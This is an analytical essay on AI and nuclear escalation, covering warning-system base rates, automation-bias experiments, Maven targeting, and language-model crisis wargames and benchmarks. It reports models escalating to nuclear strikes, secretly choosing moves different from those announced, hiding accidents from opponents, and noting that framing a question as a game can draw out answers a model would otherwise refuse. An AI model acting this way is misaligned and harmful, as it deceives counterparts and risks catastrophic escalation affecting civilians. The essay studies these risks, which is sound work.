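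Now suppose that a crisis has led officers to put the chance of attack at 1 in 100. In a million checks, they would expect 10,000 attacks, of which the system would catch 9,900, and about 990 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real would then be 91 per cent, far above the 21 per cent threshold for striking in the earlier surprise-attack game. In calm times, the chance that an alarm from the same system is real falls well short of that threshold.

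If the danger has grown, officers are right to take the alarm more seriously. If only their fear has grown, they believe the alarm is right 91 per cent of the time when it is still right only 9 per cent of the time. A better detector does not remove this problem, because the officers are wrong about how likely the enemy is to attack. To be right 91 per cent of the time when attacks are as rare as 1 in 10,000, the system could raise only about one false alarm in 100,000 checks.

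A second sensor can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the frightened officers, who now think an attack is 91 per cent likely, consult another system that also catches 99 per cent of attacks. If it shows nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 9 per cent. Ground radars could provide such a check in 1983, though they could not detect missiles until some minutes after launch.

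Machine-learning software can also contain a mistaken base rate. Because real attacks are rare, engineers have to train it on simulated ones, and they might include as many attacks as harmless events. Unless they correct for this, the software will behave as if attacks were common. With the detector in the example, it would report 99.9 per cent confidence in alarms that are right 9 per cent of the time.

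This kind of false confidence can also start outside the nuclear warning system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that leaders should also examine AI in the conventional forces, sensors and intelligence that shape their view of a crisis. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because humans were in charge throughout.

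### Do people defer to the machine?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in pictures as belonging to their own side or the enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

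People with a moderate background in AI had a 25 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that slight knowledge of a technology makes people overconfident in it. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well in practice.

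These figures do not directly measure automation bias, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer when given good advice. The estimate for the best-informed participants is also based on only 25 people, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

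| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row looks low partly because it counts all the trials, including those in which the AI was right. The last row counts only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice about half as often. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser's testing as extensive, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as unfinished. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference.

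Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people to trust AI about as much as it deserves, but their comparison of cadets with civilians has problems. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stick to their own answers. The statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, not tired officers in a war.

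Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Some of them may simply have felt sure of their first answer. Either error can kill people. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft, and three people died in the resulting accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

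Consistently accurate tools can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot may stop checking them. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too readily, and that AI adds to the pressure to produce reports quickly.

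The experiments most closely resemble the situation of the analyst, who knew that the answer came from a chatbot. They are less informative about the officers preparing to board the ship, who at first did not know that AI was involved. Training those officers to question machines would have helped little unless somebody had labelled the report as AI-generated.

### A rival with unknown software

Officers in a crisis may also have to guess how far the enemy relies on AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, tested how this uncertainty affects their choices. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played out a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers, Green and Purple, over Green's ally Orange. All of them played as Green, and none used AI. Researchers randomly split them into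 a group that knew how extensive Purple's military AI was and a group that did not.

The researchers fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis would get worse whatever the players did. Purple first quarrelled with Orange over a maritime border, then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base. In the third round it attacked Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

In the first round, both groups applied about the same overall level of pressure, and most players combined diplomacy with economic or military pressure. But the uninformed group, partly to test what Purple would do, chose middle-strength moves 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the informed group. In the third round, the uninformed group struck back significantly harder, arguing that a strong blow might end the fighting. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of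 nuclear escalation.

CSIS concludes that AI did not set off a security dilemma. The game cannot really establish this, since Purple had AI in both versions. With only 29 players, it could also have missed even a fairly large effect. The third-round result is useful evidence for the narrower point that not knowing how an enemy's AI works may make people fight harder once fighting has started.

In their discussions, many players wanted more surveillance aircraft near Purple, but some worried that Purple's software would mistake this for preparation to attack. They sent the aircraft anyway because they needed the information. Some players also pointed out that cutting Purple's communications could leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice.

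### Maven and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, analyses images and other intelligence to help the US military find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in an army corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

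Finding targets faster leaves less time to check each one unless more people check them. Suppose a staff can spend 200 hours a day on checks. Each target gets four hours if 50 are proposed a day, but only 12 minutes if 1,000 are. If one proposed target in 200 is a mistake, the staff also has five mistakes a day to find instead of one every four days. Critics raised this worry at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

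During the war, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note that one target was a school, apparently the one in Minab. If so, somebody had recorded the right information, and the check before the strike failed. This does not establish whether AI proposed the school as a target, whether software overlooked the note, or whether a slower process run entirely by people would have found it. To determine AI's role, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the building, who approved the strike, and how long those people had to review it.

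A shortage of skilled people might explain the failure without any fault in the software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a military career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A command with too few specialists and too many targets would find fast software most useful but would also have the most trouble checking it.

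People have made similar errors without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had misidentified the building. An intelligence officer had doubted the target was correct, but the strike went ahead. The attack caused a serious dispute with China but no fighting.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that outdated data or a compromised model can lead to the wrong target even when a human is formally in control. Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's language model, Claude, so an error like the one about the ship's cargo is at least possible in targeting, though this is not evidence that one happened at Minab.

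### When better information calms a crisis

CSIS complains that writers on AI and escalation often overlook how more information reduces tension. A good warning system can correct a mistaken fear as well as reinforce one. Officers who fear a 1-in-100 chance of attack should lower their estimate to about 1 in 10,000 if the detector in the earlier example stays quiet, because it would almost certainly have detected a real attack. The effect is weaker if the staff run many checks and react to any alarm, since 1,000 checks have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

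Better information can reassure one side and frighten the other. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that it had only a handful, which removed one American reason to fear a surprise attack. But the US government then announced publicly that it was far stronger, and some historians think this contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba.

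CSIS also argues that software trained on past events would rate war as unlikely, because most crises and military movements do not lead to war. A program that repeatedly showed this might help an officer convinced that war is coming, but it would have to be trained on a representative sample of past crises, not on simulations full of attacks. The officer would also have to accept its advice, and the experiments with aircraft suggest that people often reject good advice.

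AI advice might slow decisions down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, offered experts in a simulated Taiwan crisis a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely results. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked, why it recommended what it did, and how its advice compared with that of the people in the room. This is a sensible reaction, but a commander with six minutes to decide would not have time for such questions. When there is time, slower decisions leave more room for diplomacy.

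Software can also suggest options that a hurried staff would miss. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI and a team of people at George Mason University separately advised on a Taiwan Strait crisis. The team concentrated on the most urgent issues and a few large decisions, while the AI tried to cover almost everything, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. Russia's ministers could have benefited from a longer list of options in July 1914, when they wanted a partial mobilisation but their generals had not prepared one. However, the Taiwan exercise was a single game, and the advice depends heavily on the model. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that some older models recommended more escalation than others.

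A longer list is useful only if the options on it are feasible. Russia's generals knew which trains they had, but a chatbot might propose a partial mobilisation that the railways could not carry out. Officers also need to be able to check AI-generated intelligence. If the report on the Chinese ship had been marked as a chatbot's conclusion and linked to the cargo manifest, an officer could have compared the two before any aircraft took off.

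## Language models playing out crises

A language model that gets every fact about a crisis right could still recommend a reckless response. Researchers look for this by having models play governments in invented crises. Most of these tests work in much the same way:

1. The researchers write a prompt that gives the model a role, such as leader of a nuclear-armed state, and describes the crisis.
2. The model picks from a menu of actions that runs from peace talks to nuclear attack.
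3. A program works out what the move does and describes the new situation.
4. The model chooses again, usually against other models, until the turns run out or one side wins.
5. The researchers score each action so that they can compare games.

"Choosing" here only means producing text that names an option.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each game, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Scores ran from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike, so one strike offset 30 steps towards peace. All five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated at the start, and escalation did not subside over the course of a game for any of them. GPT-4-Base, which had not been through the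 usual training in which people rate a model's answers, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis with no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed. The models are long out of date, but the comparison with humans is still valuable because the larger, later studies don't include one.

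### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February 2026, is the test that attracted the most attention. It set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had the larger army.

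On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different, and both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. Broadly, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores, and a lead of five points won the game.

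Payne also built accidents into the games. Any nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating one to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent about one.

### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the 95% figure to warnings and threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applied it to nuclear use. Both figures are in Payne's paper and mean 20 games out of 21, but they refer to different moves on his scale.

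| Score | What the move involves |
|---|---|
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, forward deployment, a test explosion or a threat to enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and other population centres |

The university counted games in which both sides made a move of 125 or higher. Axios counted games in which at least one side reached 450. Payne labels everything from 450 upwards "tactical use", but that range includes the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no explosion. He writes that on three occasions a side threatened cities before anyone had reached 450. If those threats came in three different games and no nuclear strike followed, only 17 games had a strike. The number is therefore between 17 and 20, so Axios was roughly right that strikes happened in most games.

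Counting by game also makes nuclear strikes look more frequent than they were. Of about 650 moves in the tournament, Payne lists 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also ended every game with such a move, the total would be 70, about one move in nine.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases by raising GPT-5.2 moves of 950 and 725 to 1000. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but in the main text he writes that it did not. An accident could raise a move by at most three steps, and 725 is three steps below 1000, so the main text is consistent with the rules. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule. Accidents in the game could only make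 a move more violent, whereas a real failure might also stop an attack. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes the study as more carefully hedged than most headlines about it.

### How each model behaved

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
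| Action matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Chose full nuclear war | Never | Never | Once |

The first two rows leave out the games that models played against themselves.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once it was making nuclear moves, it usually went further than it had announced. It threatened cities in nine of its 14 games but never attacked them. Gemini was much less predictable at every level, and in one game it chose full nuclear war on only the fourth turn.

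GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It reached an escalation level of 450 in every game with a deadline, compared with one game in six without. It won most of its games with a deadline but lost every game against another model when there was none. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would respond with a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

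In another game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win all the mining rights in dispute. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. A strike on the last turn is attractive in a game because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Governments in a real crisis also face deadlines, but their enemies can still retaliate after a deadline passes.

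The four scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening descriptions. One said the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack, and another said it was planning to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. But he reports that in earlier rounds, when the game did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that an attack was coming. This suggests the deadline itself mattered, though he gives no figures for those rounds.

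The menu of moves included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model used any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". When one side made a nuclear move of any kind, the other de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

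In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test in which models answer single questions instead of playing games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising. In some versions they also told the model that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

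In crises, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But Gemini was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58 per cent of answers.

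A low rate per move can add up over a long game. Games in Payne's tournament averaged 31 moves. If every move carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, a game of that length would have about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one. The share of his games that included a strike was well above that, so the number of moves alone does not explain the difference. His scoring rules and choice of scenarios probably explain some of it.

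The models' answers were often unstable. Asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its answers and a non-nuclear option in others. The answers also varied greatly with the country being advised. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The added sentences mattered less. The version that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

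A model's behaviour in crises was also a poor predictor of its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

### Changing the prompt and the settings

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with changes that any user could make. They reran one of Rivera's scenarios with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and so seemed likely to escalate. First they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Separately, they kept the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

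| Version | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Prompt asks for a strategy that balances goals and risks | 4.61 |
| Prompt asks for ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |

A third addition to the prompt, a short summary of research on escalation, lowered the score by only 8 per cent. There were about six nuclear actions across the ten games with the original settings, and none when the prompt asked for ways to de-escalate.

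Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but they come from one small model, and the scoring ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. If one prompt can reduce escalation, a different one could increase it, as the added sentences did in the benchmark.

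A low temperature is safer only if the model's most likely answer is safe. At a temperature close to zero, a model that gives a nuclear strike a 5 per cent chance would almost never choose it, but a model that gives it a 60 per cent chance would choose it almost every time. In the benchmark, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were to questions that it also answered with non-nuclear options, so a lower temperature might remove many of them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

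### Do the games reward escalation?

The rules of Payne's game gave territory to whichever side escalated further and did not penalize casualties. When Claude played itself, one side was close to defeat on turn 5. Two turns later it threatened the enemy's cities while the other side made a lesser threat, and it won the game outright. Making concessions could only lose a side territory, because the game had no way to reach a settlement. The absence of concessions is therefore less alarming than Payne suggests.

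In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) designed a game in which a nuclear launch was the winning move. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move against an enemy that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the state's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Five models launched most or nearly all of the time, even when their side was certain to win anyway. Those launches may show only that a model pursues the goal it is given.

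Models given the same rules behaved differently, so the rules alone cannot explain their behavior. In English-language games, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back even as it kept losing ground. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states played by AI. At first, the two sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations.

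What these studies lack is human players under the same rules. People might also escalate once they noticed that it won territory.

The answer options also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "none of the above" added. Models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 of those answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. With the original options, some of them would have counted as refusals to cooperate.

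### Games without real stakes

A simulated strike kills nobody, and models are often told in their prompts that the crisis is simulated. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in a board game. The launch rates therefore measure how the models behave when they are told they are playing a game, which weakens the comparison with a real crisis. The same framing is also a danger, because an officer could get an answer that a model would otherwise refuse to give by calling the question an exercise.

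Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. His games cannot test this, and adding human players would not be enough, because people in a wargame are not afraid of dying.

### When the wording changes

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players each decide whether to cooperate. Describing the same game in different words significantly changed how often the models cooperated.

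Touchent found much larger effects. When its side was already sure to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. When told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37 per cent of runs. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the large differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Other models, including GPT-5.2, launched almost every time in any language.

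Results like these make it hard to call a model aggressive or restrained in general. This instability is a problem for military users because two staffs could describe the same crisis in slightly different words and get opposite advice, and neither would know that the wording was the reason.

Findings about one model may also not hold for another. Jensen and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the versions they tested. Their study, Payne's and Touchent's all used models released no later than mid-2026.

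### Nobody has put a model in charge

There is no public sign that any state lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving a model that decision.

Models already play roles in exercises. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame that tried out AI as the opponent of NATO defence attachés. Models may also help write the assessments and options that reach a leader. For that work, how often a model suggests a nuclear threat matters more than whether it would launch a nuclear strike in a game. A leader who would immediately reject a proposed strike might seriously consider making a threat, especially if it were listed beside milder options.

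### Fixed responses, first moves and fatalism

The war plans of 1914 prescribed the same response whatever leaders learned during the crisis. The models mostly had the opposite fault, because their answers changed when the wording or deadline changed, or when the same prompt was run again. They came closest to a fixed response in Payne's games, where they never conceded anything. Unlike Russia's ministers in July 1914, however, they had other options ready and did not use them. Running a model at a very low temperature would make it more like a fixed plan, because it would give nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, but its users might not know the answer in advance.

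There is some evidence that models rush to strike first, but mainly when the prompt encourages it. In one scenario, Payne told both sides that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched its full nuclear attack, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Given the same warning in another game, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, writing that the intelligence might be wrong and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Across all the scenarios, the side that Payne named as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If both sides were equally likely to win each game, the aggressor would still win at least 10 about 41 per cent of the time.

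Fatalism is harder to find. Payne reports that in every game about a rising power and a declining one, models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. He treats this as strong support for theories of preventive war. But Claude was at least partly repeating its instructions, since its reasoning cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

The models' predictions are better evidence, because the models had to produce them themselves. A fatalist should expect worse moves than the enemy actually makes. Gemini overestimated its opponents' moves by an average of 55 points on Payne's scale, GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43, and Claude was nearly right on average. Only Gemini tended to expect worse moves than its opponents made, which is closer to pessimism than to a belief that nothing can prevent war.

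The evidence so far points more to a readiness to escalate that varies with the model, the rules and the wording than to the mechanisms of 1914. Researchers could test for those mechanisms directly. They could give a model the surprise-attack game described earlier, with its threshold of about 21 per cent, and change only the stated chance of an attack, setting it at 10 per cent in some runs and 30 per cent in others. A model that struck at 10 per cent would be too quick to pre-empt. To test for fatalism, they could let the model make a small concession that cut the chance of war by a stated amount, and see whether it did so.

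## The race to field military AI

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered American forces to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Outside researchers work more slowly. Payne, for example, published his crisis games about two months after the newest model he tested came out. If the Pentagon meets its target, commanders will often have a model before outside researchers have studied how it behaves in a crisis.

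### What the Pentagon ordered

The 30-day target comes from a six-page strategy issued by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and named seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work ranging from planning campaigns to striking targets. GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial language models. Each project had six months to hold a first demonstration.

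Hegseth also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and security rules unless the law requires them. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In June the White House told the Pentagon in a memorandum to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

The results have been uneven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status. The portal has made the most visible progress. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on it at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In May, the Pentagon had also raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced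 models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

The Pentagon's capacity for testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office by about half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI. When Kane and Chaudhry wrote their article, the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but in the article the two favour fast adoption and complain that the Pentagon lacks the people and equipment to manage it.

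### Money for drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to coordinate drones across the armed services. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reported that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in 2027 funding for the group that manages this work, about 240 times the $226 million it received in 2026.

In mid-October, Hegseth was seeking roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems as part of a $350 billion defence package, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Congress had not agreed to this, and the House had backed only $60 billion for the whole package, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. News outlets describe the drone requests differently, and the sums probably overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the build-up.

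The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for its first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Drones are arriving before the command. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the United States has about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*).

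### China's programmes and worries

Much less is public about China's spending. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from the previous year and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. China's official defence budget has since grown by about 7 per cent a year. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 the armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones, though a parade is poor evidence of how well they work.

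FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how China turns civilian AI into military equipment through state-directed projects, competitions and contracts. The Pentagon is trying to use its seven projects to spread AI through a much less centralised set of organisations.

Some Chinese specialists share Western worries about escalation. After talking to Chinese officials and scholars, the American analyst Gregory Allen reported in 2019 that some feared AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely because there were no clear norms for its use. In 2024 the researcher Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI and found doubts about whether the systems could be trusted. These remarks are evidence that some people in Beijing care about safety, though they are a poor guide to what China's leaders will buy.

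### Is this an arms race?

In an arms race, each side arms partly in response to the other. In 2019 the political scientist Heather Roff called the term "arms race" misleading for AI, which is a general technology with many civilian uses. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race by the usual measures. He still thought competition could tempt militaries to cut corners on safety.

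The new American request weakens Scharre's argument about money but does not overturn it. Even $54.6 billion would be less than 4 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the administration wants for defence. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a similar request, for $53.6 billion. That request includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack. More than half the money would therefore go to defences and supplies, which should alarm a rival less than attack drones would.

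The American build-up is not simply a response to China. Michael says that the drone war in Ukraine caught the United States "flat-footed", and the public text of Hegseth's strategy never names China. There is some evidence that China has reacted to the United States. In 2017 the analyst Elsa Kania described how closely Chinese officers had studied the Third Offset, a 2014 American plan to stay ahead through autonomy and AI.

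Competition in drones is closer to an arms race than competition in software, because outsiders can at least count drones and see some reaction between rivals. The statistics linking arms races to war are a poor guide to either kind of competition, since they are based on total military spending.

### The argument for racing

The usual case for moving fast has three premises:

1. The rival will field military AI whatever we do.
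2. Falling behind would be worse than fielding unsafe systems.
3. Nobody can verify a promise of restraint.

General Chris Donahue, who used the Maven targeting system to help Ukraine, stated the first premise: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." Kraus (2026) calls this fatalistic in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The premise is largely true of drones, which every major military is buying. But a rival that is certain to field drones may still test them first. The premise also does not establish how much time there is. Michael believes China is six months to a year behind in AI. If he is right, testing each new model for 90 days would use up a quarter to half of the American lead.

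Hegseth's strategy states the second premise: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what people intend. The strategy does not estimate either risk, and which is greater could depend on the system. Suppose two states each choose between testing their systems and rushing them into service. The table gives one state's payoffs if the untested systems turn out to work.

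| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 10 | 2 |
| State rushes | 12 | 6 |

Rushing is better whatever the rival does. Suppose that faults in untested systems reduce their owner's payoff by 3 on average, through friendly-fire deaths or false alarms. Rushing is then worth 9 if the rival tests and 3 if it rushes, so each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. If faults reduce the payoff by 5, rushing is worth only 7 or 1 respectively, and testing is better in both cases.

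A state may gain from fielding a small attack drone before it is fully reliable, because a drone that fails usually just misses, and the makers can fix the next batch. Software that warns of a nuclear attack surely shouldn't be rushed in this way, because the harm from one false alarm could outweigh any advantage of having it first.

A state often cannot verify what its rival is doing, since the difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting. But it needs to know only when its own best choice depends on what the rival does. If faults in its systems would do enough harm, it should test them even if it is sure the rival is cheating.

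Even if all three premises were true, racing would be justified only if it were better than the alternatives. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes this point about AI powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage. A government can build such systems more slowly, or spend the money on defenses against a rival's systems, without giving up AI altogether.

### Can talk of a race start one?

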